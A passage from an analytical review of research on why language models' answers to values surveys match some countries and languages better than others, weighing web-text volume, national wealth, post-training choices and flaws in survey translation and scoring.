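| Indonesia | 0.76 | 1.2% |
| Vietnam | 0.73 | 1.1% |
| Tanzania | 0.69 | 0.0015% |
| Turkey | 0.66 | 1.8% |
| Portugal | 0.62 | 3.7% |

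The correlation between the two columns depends heavily on the top row.

| | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Web share | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Logarithm of web share | 0.35 | 0.02 |

English has more than eight times the web share of any other language in the table, and the United States has by far the highest ratio. The other fourteen countries are bunched together, so a line from them to the United States fits very well. Without the United States, the variance explained falls from 81% to 12%, and on the logarithmic scale that Kazemi and colleagues use, it is zero.

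Fourteen countries are too few to rule out a link. The Fisher method gives a 95% range of about −0.51 to 0.55 for the last figure in the table, and only three of the countries (India, the Philippines and Tanzania) have main languages below the 0.1% line. The calculation also leaves out France, Egypt, Thailand, Pakistan and Bangladesh, because Kazemi and colleagues don't list those countries' languages. It doesn't overturn the result for 21 languages, which came from a different survey and score and included eight languages with very little text. But it means that Sukiennik and colleagues' correlation mostly shows that models do well on the United States, and is weak support for the idea that text matters in general.

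The study is not good evidence for wealth either. The United States also has the largest economy in the sample, so it could affect the GDP correlation in the same way. Portugal is Western and fairly rich, but it ranks second from the bottom of the 20 countries, well below India and the Philippines. The Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam have broadly similar incomes per head. Indonesian and Vietnamese have more than 800 times the web share of Filipino, yet the Philippines has the highest ratio of the three. Factors other than wealth and the amount of text in Filipino could help explain this. English is an official language in the Philippines, and the country was an American colony for almost half a century.

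### Distance from American values

Atari and colleagues tested closeness to Western values directly. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 responses to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

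They then calculated how closely the model's average answers followed people's average answers in each country across 262 survey variables. They compared this similarity with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 countries. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that the model's answers tended to be less similar to people's answers in countries that differ more from the United States. Similarity also correlated at 0.85 with both the logarithm of GDP per person and the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, and at 0.69 with the percentage of people who use the internet.

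The researchers compared a single set of the model's answers with every country's. Because those answers were close to the United States', countries that resemble the United States had to score better than those that don't. The amount of text in Kyrgyz or Amharic isn't needed to explain that pattern. Wealth may have predicted similarity so well for the same reason, since people in rich countries tend to hold more secular and individualist values, as Americans do compared with most of the world.

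Defenders of the text-volume view can argue that the model's values are close to those of the United States because so much of its training text is in English. Atari and colleagues also think the training data are the most likely cause. But this changes the claim, because if English text sets a model's default values and other countries' scores depend on their distance from those defaults, the amount of text in their own languages does not explain those scores, even though it correlates with them.

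The models' default answers aren't exactly American. Atari and colleagues broke the answers down statistically and found two dimensions on which the model was unlike any of the human populations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how acceptable people find 150 everyday scenarios. Each scenario paired a behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with a particular situation. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared these default answers with what people in 90 societies had said, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness. The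 defaults therefore resemble the models' own estimates of American norms, which are not very accurate.

All this concerns what a model expresses when the prompt doesn't specify whose answers to give. Kazemi and colleagues named a country in every prompt, so their model could have moved away from its default answers, but it may not have moved far enough. Eriksson and colleagues named societies in their main test, and the models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. A model that moves only part of the way from its default to the right answer will still make its largest errors about the countries farthest from that default.

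### Larger errors in poorer countries

Several other studies compare models' errors with national wealth. In the most relevant one, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with the full distribution of WVS answers in 59 countries. The models were more accurate about people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. The researchers examined GDP per person, internet use, innovation, quality of government and Hofstede's cultural dimensions, but not the amount of text in each country's language. Their result is consistent with both the wealth view and the text-volume view.

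*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) covers the most countries. It uses a survey that asked 129,902 people in 125 countries what share of their compatriots they thought would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Four models predicted the average guess in each country. Their errors were larger in poorer countries and those with less internet access, but the link was modest. Depending on the model, internet access explained between 8% and 24% of the variation in error, and GDP per person between 11% and 27%. A linear relationship with GDP per person therefore left at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The survey question was about what people believe about others, rather than their own values.

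One result from that study supports the idea that survey research matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions were off by 7.6 percentage points on average when the researchers gave it only a country's name. When they also told it how willing people in the country were to pay, the error fell to 5.4 points. A single survey result improved the prediction without any extra text in the local language, and rich countries have many more such results published.

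In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 1,000 WVS respondents from each of 64 countries, based on each person's age, income, health, country and other details. After adjusting for people's characteristics, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. Errors were larger where HDI, GDP per person and internet use were low. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the part of the error that people's characteristics could explain followed this pattern, but the remaining differences in error between countries were largely unrelated to development.

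Some of this pattern may have nothing to do with what the models' training text contains about poor countries. All the methods, including ordinary regression, made their largest errors about people with very low life satisfaction, which is not itself a value. If such people are more common in poor countries, errors will be larger there even for a method that predicts equally well for similar people in every country.

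The study also includes a small experiment with Claude, which had been overestimating life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. The researchers told it that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Its errors there fell substantially, although a gap remained. In the climate study, too, a little information about a population made up for part of what the model lacked.

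Eriksson and colleagues examined why models are more accurate for more developed societies. They first removed each society's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The remaining error fell as HDI rose, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 across the four models. This is about as strong as the link between web share and error in GPT-4o. But the more developed societies in their sample also had more typical norms, and people there distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Both features are associated with smaller errors, and adjusting for them removed most of the link with development, and in some cases all of it.

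So the models may do better on developed societies because those societies' norms are easier to predict, not because the models have learned more about them. This fits the idea that closeness to a model's default matters, though the relevant comparison here is with the other societies in the survey rather than the United States. It fits less well with the idea that wealth helps by producing more research and news coverage. The evidence is limited because most of the people surveyed were students and the scenarios concern manners more than religion or politics.

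### Rich and poor people in the same country

A language's web share is the same for all its speakers, so it can't explain why a model agrees more with some of them than with others. Wightman and colleagues provide evidence on these differences. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked the models 47 questions in English about values and opinions, without naming a country, and gave each respondent a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the models' answers matched their own.

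The models agreed more with people who had more education, more money and white-collar jobs, and less with religious people. The gap in agreement between respondents who felt most and least comfortable on their household's income was 0.039. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The largest gap between countries was 0.09, with Sweden highest and Bulgaria lowest.

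A person's country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Fifteen personal characteristics together explained about as much, or somewhat less. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%. The characteristics therefore explain some variation that country does not, and models match some people in a country better than others.

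The results for internet use only half support the plausible reply that educated and well-off people write more of the text. The people who spent the most time online matched the models well, as we would expect if that were the explanation, but so did the people who spent little or no time online, who can't have written much of the training data.

Wightman and colleagues also checked whether countries differ only because their populations have different characteristics. They reweighted each country's sample so that all had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The gaps between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the typical spread between country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Well-educated, financially comfortable Bulgarians still match the models less closely than similar Swedes do.

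This result is evidence against a simple version of the wealth view, in which models match rich people and rich countries have more of them. It doesn't rule out an effect of national wealth. The survey records income relative to others in the respondent's own country, so reweighting treats a high-income Bulgarian as equivalent to a high-income Swede, who probably earns much more. National wealth could also have an effect through schools, media or politics, which influence everyone in a country.

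The choice of questions also matters. On the 21 questions about basic values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or success, country explained much less for most of the models. Much of the difference between countries seems to come from more political subjects, such as gay rights, climate change and the European Union.

### Separating wealth from text

None of these studies weighs wealth against web text in a single calculation. The usual tool would be a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities go together once the part of each that follows a third has been taken out. Here, it would show whether countries with more text than their wealth would predict also have better alignment than their wealth would predict. With r for each ordinary correlation, the formula is:

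partial r = (r text–alignment − r text–wealth × r wealth–alignment) ÷ √[(1 − r² text–wealth) × (1 − r² wealth–alignment)]

Kazemi and colleagues' result for GPT-4o gives a correlation of 0.66 between text and alignment. Suppose that wealth correlates at 0.7 with both text and alignment. Those two figures are invented, since nobody has published them for the 21 languages. The calculation is then:

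(0.66 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ √[(1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.49)] = 0.17 ÷ 0.51 = 0.33

Text would explain 44% of the variation in alignment on its own, but only 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation that wealth leaves unexplained. The result is very sensitive to the invented figures.

| Correlation of wealth with both text and alignment | Partial correlation of text and alignment | Share of remaining variation explained |
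|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.3% |

A modest change in how strongly wealth correlates with the other two variables would be enough to make the amount of text look important or irrelevant. The small sample of 21 languages adds much more uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.33 would run from about −0.13 to 0.68, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the original one.

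A good objection to controlling for wealth is that wealth may improve alignment by producing text. As a country gets richer, more of its people learn to write, buy phones and post their opinions, and models learn from what they post. Text would then be the direct cause of better alignment, and wealth an indirect one. A partial correlation counts only the differences in text that wealth doesn't predict, so it leaves out the text that exists because a country became rich, even though models learned from that text too. Controlling for wealth would therefore make a real effect of text look much smaller than it is.

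Researchers could test this reply. If wealth affects alignment only through the amount of text, it should not help predict alignment once we control for text. With the correlations at 0.66 and 0.7, wealth would correlate with alignment at only 0.7 × 0.66, or 0.46. In the invented example, that correlation is 0.7, and the partial correlation after controlling for text is still 0.44. A result like that would suggest that wealth also affects alignment in some other way, such as through survey research or through values nearer the model's defaults.

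Even then, wealth could appear to matter separately just because it is a better guide than web share to how much a population writes. Web share measures text much less accurately than official statistics measure national income. When an analysis includes one rough measure and one accurate one, the accurate one tends to pick up some of the other's effect.

Wealth and the amount of text in a language are at least partly distinct. Occhini and colleagues studied 6,003 languages and found two clusters of indicators. One contains internet use, HDI and education. The other contains language resources, such as the amount of text in Common Crawl, the number of datasets and the number of active Wikipedia users. A language's position on each predicts how many models developers have built for it, and the two effects are about the same size.

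Their method partly produces that separation, because it looks for unrelated components. They also measure the number of models, which doesn't show whether those models reflect speakers' values. And many of the 6,003 languages are small languages in rich places, such as California and Queensland, where high incomes and scarce text occur together. Value surveys rarely cover such languages. Wealth and text are much harder to separate in a sample like Kazemi and colleagues', where all eight low-resource languages come from fairly poor countries.

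In the trolley-problem study by Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B did about as well in a group of small languages, some from rich countries such as Iceland, as in very large ones. The wealth view would predict this. But the model did slightly better still in Hindi, and India is neither rich nor especially close to the United States in its values.

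## The view that post-training and developers set a model's values

After pretraining, a language model can continue a sermon, a party manifesto or a teenager's blog with opinions that suit each. Developers then use post-training to give a chatbot a more consistent voice. On this view, their choices determine which of the many perspectives in the pretraining data the chatbot expresses. Training on another million pages of Hausa would make its Hausa more fluent, but its answers about divorce would still follow the developers' sample answers and ratings, most of which are in English.

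The view can still explain the correlation between web share and alignment. It then becomes a version of the closeness explanation in which the models' default values come from post-training instead of English web text. Companies may also put more work into post-training for some languages than others, as Kazemi and colleagues suspected when they found that English, German and Japanese were outliers.

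Developers have far more control over post-training than over pretraining, which mostly reflects what is online. They choose who rates the answers, who writes the examples and which tasks to include. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that one open collection of training examples was 86.9% English and another was 99.9%. They also note that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

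### Before and after post-training

Ryan and colleagues compared *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with the chatbots that developers built on them. They took 245 opinion questions that pollsters had asked in the United States and six other countries, and measured how closely each model's probabilities for the possible answers matched each country's responses. The table shows, in percentage points of similarity, how much closer Meta's Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in three of the other countries.

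| Compared with | Base model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots in the study shifted in the same direction. They did not change significantly relative to Germany and Australia. The shifts are small, but the amount of text on the web can't explain them, because each chatbot had the same pretraining as its base model. Post-training also improved the models' reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, which included Arabic and Swahili. Fluency and values can therefore change independently, as this view predicts.

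Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were slightly closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans. This may be only weak evidence against the text-volume view, because base models often spread their probability over several answers, which can resemble the responses of a country where opinion is divided.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' expressed values changed during post-training. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to imitate sample answers, and continues with *preference tuning*, where it learns to favour the better of two answers. At intervals during training, the researchers put 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

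Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. A small Llama 3 model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and this shift was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. These differences matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them values.

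Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on standard datasets then changes little. That conclusion seems too strong, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. But most of the changes were smaller, probably because the paired answers in these datasets tend to differ in style rather than position. When the researchers made pairs that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, shifted the models' answers a good deal, especially towards positions they already favoured.

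None of this shows whose values the models acquired, because a neutral answer about immigration is not particularly American or Nigerian. The researchers left the role of pretraining for later work.

Post-training can also exaggerate a small imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers typical of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. All the groups were American, so the result may not hold for differences between countries. If it does, a modest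 American majority among the opinions in the post-training data would make a chatbot favour American opinions by much more than their share of the data.

### Can a model set its default values aside?

A model's defaults shouldn't affect Kazemi and colleagues' results much if the model can set them aside when a prompt names a country. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether post-training weakens that ability. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas, always rewarding one side of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

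With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the other side; in far fewer, they refused. So post-training could increase a model's errors about Nigerians even when the prompt asks for a Nigerian's answer.

The loss was easy to reverse. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had almost entirely lost both abilities and briefly trained them to recognise which answer matched which side. Both abilities returned to over 90%, while the trained default mostly stayed. Some of that recovery may be due to similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts. The original training was also likely more one-sided than any company's, so although the experiment shows what post-training can do, it doesn't measure how much post-training has changed ChatGPT.

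Training on one country's preferences doesn't fully solve the problem either. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that DPO on such data moved models in the right direction for each country, but the models still differed less from one another than the countries do.

### Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese

Rystrøm and colleagues designed a test of whether models get their values from pretraining or post-training. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country and make up a small share of training data. If models learn values from pretraining text, prompts in Danish should produce answers that match Danish opinion. If the values come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should be closer to American opinion.

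The researchers tested nine models from Google's Gemma family, the research institute AI2's OLMo family and OpenAI's turbo series in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. For each model and language, they collected 111 to 299 usable sets of imagined survey replies and compared them with World Values Survey (WVS) results. In Danish, only one model matched Americans better than Danes, and in Dutch, none matched Americans better than the Dutch. But all nine leaned towards the United States in English and Portuguese. In English, this means they matched Americans better than people in other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and the United Kingdom.

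The Danish and Dutch results count against the view that post-training alone sets a model's values. According to an earlier version of the study, Gemma's instruction training was mainly in English, yet at most one Gemma model leaned towards American values in Danish.

However, models could match Danes without having learned anything from Danish text. Chatbots tend to give liberal, secular answers, and Danes are more liberal than Americans on many of these topics. For example, about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with nearly 40% of Americans. Wightman and colleagues asked every question in English, and the models they tested still matched Swedes best. Rystrøm and colleagues found that answers were less consistent between languages than within one. This shows that the prompt language affects the answers, but it doesn't establish that Danish prompts made them more Danish.

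Portuguese is harder to explain. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text from a single culture protects a model against American bias, while text from several countries doesn't. But Portuguese text may not be very mixed. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined passages with cultural content in CulturaX, a large collection of web text. Of the Portuguese passages that could be linked to a place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. German text was less concentrated, with 63% concerning Germany. Comparing models with two countries at once may be part of the problem, since no single set of answers can closely match both Brazilians and the Portuguese.

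#### Better language skills, better alignment?

Rystrøm and colleagues also asked whether models with better language skills match local values more closely. They measured skill with benchmark tests and fitted a regression of roughly this form:

alignment = model's own baseline + a × self-consistency + b × multilingual ability

The self-consistency term allows for erratic answers, and b is positive if the more capable models in a family have better alignment. The published version of the study gives these values:

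| Family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |

All the Gemma coefficients are statistically significant. In contrast, OpenAI's more capable models matched English and Portuguese speakers less well. If models acquired speakers' values by becoming fluent in their language, the other families should show the same pattern as Gemma. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill helps up to a point, after which the preferences of developers and raters matter more. That would fit the post-training view, but nine models in three families are too few to establish a threshold.

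The study is also a poor test of text volume. It covers four European languages, none of them low-resource, and compares models within each language, where the amount of web text is the same for every model. Models may still match speakers' values better in languages with more text, even if language skill has no consistent effect within each language.

### American and Chinese models

If developers determine a model's values, models from Chinese companies should differ from American ones in the same direction as Chinese people differ from Americans. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that they do, on all six Hofstede dimensions. They took 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 whether they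 agreed. The American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese. Each answer counted for or against the relevant dimensions, on a scale from −2 to 2.

That comparison makes the difference look much larger than it is because it used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. The next table uses the scores Negru and colleagues list for all the relevant statements, again with each model in its home language. The differences between the scores were calculated for this report.

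| Dimension | Gap between the American and Chinese averages | Gap between the two American models | Gap between the two Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Achievement and success | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | under 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Indulgence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

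On every dimension, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 differ more from each other than the American average differs from the Chinese average. Qwen2.5 fits Chinese scores fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1 scores about as low as the American models on acceptance of unequal power and highest of the four on indulgence. With two models per country, this is weak evidence that a developer's nationality matters. The same four models also helped classify the statements by dimension, although human annotators checked a sample.

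Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more likely source of the differences they found. They argue that developers are unlikely to have manipulated the pretraining data on a large scale because the web is so large and varied. But pretraining data could cause the differences without deliberate manipulation. A Chinese company could include more Chinese text simply because it wants a model that is good at Chinese.

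Other studies find little sign of Chinese values in Chinese models. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's Values Survey Module without naming a country, then added up each model's distance from each of six countries across the six dimensions. Five models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest, at 52 points, compared with 87 for GPT-5 and 114 for Claude Opus 4. The two DeepSeek models were further from China than from any other country. When DeepSeek-V3 was prompted to answer as someone from China, its distance from China fell from 314 points to 189, which is still an average of more than 30 points per dimension.

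Two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran in their values, which neither the models' nationality nor the amount of Persian text would predict. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's values reflect its training data and not its country of origin. Their results support the claim about country of origin better than the claim about training data, because they didn't examine any training data.

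In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models. They used 19 WVS questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral values. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by about 0.30, on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. This calculation excludes five models that refused some questions.

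Much of the gap came from a few subjects. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values, so Chinese developers seem unlikely to have created this gap deliberately.

When Chinese and American models differ, the difference can be the reverse of the one between Chinese and American people. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, was more likely than an American model to treat a big smile as ideal, although preferring broad smiles is more typical of Americans.

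These findings count strongly against the idea that developers pass on their national values. They count less against the idea that post-training sets a model's values, because companies in both countries may use similar methods and data. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless favours an American view of morality. They also mention *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models. In the opinion-mixture experiments by Liu and colleagues, distillation passed on a model's preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers to mathematics problems could therefore also acquire American values. But Chinese companies also train on English web text, so pretraining could explain the resemblance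 too.

### What post-training has to work with

Defenders of the text-volume view can reply that post-training only brings out perspectives that the model learned in pretraining. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained could take either side of a dilemma at the start, and a little extra training restored that ability. A model trained on hardly any Hausa text may have no comparable ability to restore when someone asks what Hausa speakers think about divorce.

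Ryan and colleagues found a case in which post-training barely changed opinions from pretraining. They studied Starling, a chatbot whose preference tuning used a *reward model*, a separate program that scores answers. On 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, the reward model's ranking of countries was very similar to Americans' opinions of them (a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the poll). But Starling's own rankings stayed close to those of its base model. The researchers conclude that preference tuning has little effect on opinions it doesn't cover. Values did spread to new topics in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, but every training example in those experiments promoted the same value.

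Sahu and colleagues measured how much cultural material is available at each stage. They used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from public datasets for content such as local customs, holidays and preferences.

| Dataset and stage | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|
| CulturaX, pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci, supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback, preference tuning | 18% |
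| OpenThoughts, training in reasoning | 0.8% |

The drop supports both sides. If post-training contains little about most cultures, it could easily push models towards a common default. It also can't teach them much about Hausa speakers, so whatever models know about those speakers must come from pretraining.

The exact figures should be read with some caution. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the users' prompts for the later stages. They sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in a real training run. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Still, these problems probably don't fully explain a fall from 65% to 12%, since much of the later data is mathematics and code.

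They then tried to improve a small multilingual model by adding labels for culture, place and subject to its fine-tuning data. Its accuracy at judging behaviour by local norms rose by 8 percentage points, but its score on everyday facts about different cultures fell by 1 point. This result would be expected under the reply if the labels helped the model use its existing knowledge without adding to it. However, the experiment covered only one small model, and neither test measures agreement with a population's values.

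If missing text is the main reason models match Hausa speakers' values less well than Germans', the gap should already exist in a base model, whereas most of it should appear later if post-training is the main reason. Ryan and colleagues come closest to testing this, and their results for Nigeria favour the post-training explanation. But their Nigerian figures cover the whole country, so we can infer little about Hausa speakers from them.

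## The view that translation, survey design and scoring produce the pattern

The explanations so far assume that models really misjudge Hausa speakers more than Germans. Part of the gap could instead come from how researchers measure it. Measurement error can explain a link with web share only if it is worse for languages with little text. An error that affected all languages equally would leave their ranking much the same.

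### Half of the human average

Kazemi and colleagues' 50% rule allows smaller differences between the model's answers and people's answers where people choose low numbers. On a scale of 1 to 10, a model that is one point too high is off by 62.5% where people average 1.6, which counts as an error, but by only 15.6% where they average 6.4, which doesn't. If the scale were numbered in the opposite direction, 1.6 would become 9.4, and the same one-point difference would no longer count as an error.

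Fourteen of the 94 questions ask whether acts such as abortion, divorce or stealing are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They make up most of the ethics topic, one of the three topics on which results were worse for the low-resource languages. In Wave 7 of the World Values Survey (2023), 1,071 of the 1,230 people sampled in Ethiopia said that abortion is never justifiable, compared with 294 of 1,200 in Greece. The average answer was 1.68 in Ethiopia and 4.58 in Greece.

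Published averages from the previous wave show a similar contrast. Germans averaged 6.50 on divorce in 2013, while Nigerians averaged 2.68 on divorce and 2.13 on abortion in 2012 (World Values Survey, 2021). The table applies the 50% rule to these five averages.

| Country and question | Human average | Answers that pass | Answers that would pass if the scale ran the other way | Error of a model that always answers 5 |
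|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, abortion | 1.68 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 6.3 | 198% |
| Nigeria, abortion | 2.13 | 1.1 to 3.2 | 1 to 6.6 | 134% |
| Nigeria, divorce | 2.68 | 1.3 to 4.0 | 1 to 6.8 | 87% |
| Greece, abortion | 4.58 | 2.3 to 6.9 | 1.4 to 7.8 | 9% |
| Germany, divorce | 6.50 | 3.3 to 9.8 | 4.3 to 8.8 | 23% |

These averages cover whole countries, not only people who took the survey in Amharic or Hausa, and the Ethiopian and Greek averages are unweighted. Even so, a model that answers 5 to every question, without using any information about these countries, passes in Greece and Germany and fails in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Real models may behave similarly. Sukiennik and colleagues found that the models' answers for all 20 countries were close to the middle of the scale on nearly every Hofstede dimension.

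The rule can also penalise a model for giving the best answer. If someone asks for a Nigerian citizen's view of abortion, the best single guess is probably 1, since an average of 2.13 suggests that most people chose it. But 1 is 53% below 2.13, so it counts as an error.

#### Other thresholds

Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that their 50% cutoff is arbitrary, and they show that the link with web share also appears at other thresholds. This is a fair reply to the charge that they picked a convenient number, but it doesn't solve the problem of low averages, because every threshold is a percentage of the human average. At 10%, a model has to come within 0.17 points of the Ethiopian average but only within 0.46 points of the Greek one. The model that always answers 5 fails on all three African averages and passes on both European ones at any threshold from 24% to 86%.

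High thresholds may make matters worse. On a four-point scale where people average 2.5, the most extreme answers are off by only 60% of that average. If the threshold is higher than that, no answer to the question can count as an error, while answers to a question with an average of 1.5 still can. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the weaker link at high thresholds to some scales being short.

#### How much of the gap this could explain

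The "justifiable" questions can't account for the whole gap. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing, bribery and wife-beating, so the rule is about equally strict on those questions in Germany and Nigeria. Even liberal publics don't approve of everything on the list. King's College London reports that in Britain in 2022, 64% of people thought divorce was justifiable but only 19% thought suicide was. The rule is likely to favour high-resource languages mainly on abortion, divorce, euthanasia and sex before marriage. Those four questions out of 94 can change a country's error rate by at most 4.3 percentage points, but the error rates on Kazemi and colleagues' map range from below 15% in some countries to above 30% in others.

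The four-point questions about security could also add to the effect. On these, 1 means that crime is very frequent or that people worry about war very much, so averages should be lowest, and the rule strictest, where life is most dangerous. Security is another of the three topics on which low-resource languages did worse. The percentage error also depends on the number at which a scale starts. If people average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2, a model that averages 1.33 is off by 67%. If the same three options are numbered from 1 to 3, the model is off by 30%.

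The best evidence that the 50% rule didn't create the link comes from the three-point rule that Kazemi and colleagues later abandoned. That rule didn't depend on the human average, and Mandarin still stood out for having more errors than its web share would predict. This implies that error rates fell as web share rose, though Kazemi and colleagues don't say how closely. The three-point rule was also flawed, because it stretched every scale to run from 1 to 10. One step on a four-point scale became three points, so a model could fail by one step there but had to be three steps off on a ten-point scale. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also measured distance along the scale rather than as a percentage, and DeepSeek-R1 still did worse on Myanmar and Egypt than on the United States.

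Answering 5 is also a worse guess for Nigeria than for Germany. On divorce, it is off by 2.3 points in Nigeria and 1.5 in Germany. The Nigerian error is about one and a half times as large as the German one, but the 50% rule makes it appear nearly four times as large, so the rule probably exaggerates a real difference.

### Faults of translation

WVS teams work from a master questionnaire in English. Each has to translate it into every language that at least 15% of the country's people speak, according to the World Values Survey. The native speakers who checked these translations for Kazemi and colleagues found a number of problems:

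- In Shona, some questions used unfamiliar wording and were "not quite right".
- The Hausa version used *ta'addanci*, which means terrorism, where the English has "crime".
- The Swahili word *imani* doesn't fully convey "religion".
- In Russian, the word for "housewife" means something more like an owner who is at home.
- "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" became, in Vietnamese, a statement about a mother who spends too much time working.

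Kazemi and colleagues gave the model the same wording that people had answered, so a bad translation need not lower the model's score. The Vietnamese version of the statement mentioned too much work, which probably led more people to agree with it, but a model that processed the wording accurately would reflect that in its answers.

Scores can mislead when the model and the public interpret a question differently. The prompt told the model that it was answering the World Values Survey, so a model that has seen the English questionnaire many times might recognise the question and answer the English version instead. Suppose that Vietnamese people would average 2.5 on the English statement, where 1 means strong agreement, but average 1.6 on the stronger Vietnamese one. A model that answers 2.5 would match Vietnamese opinion on the English statement, but its answer would be 56% off the survey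 average and count as an error.

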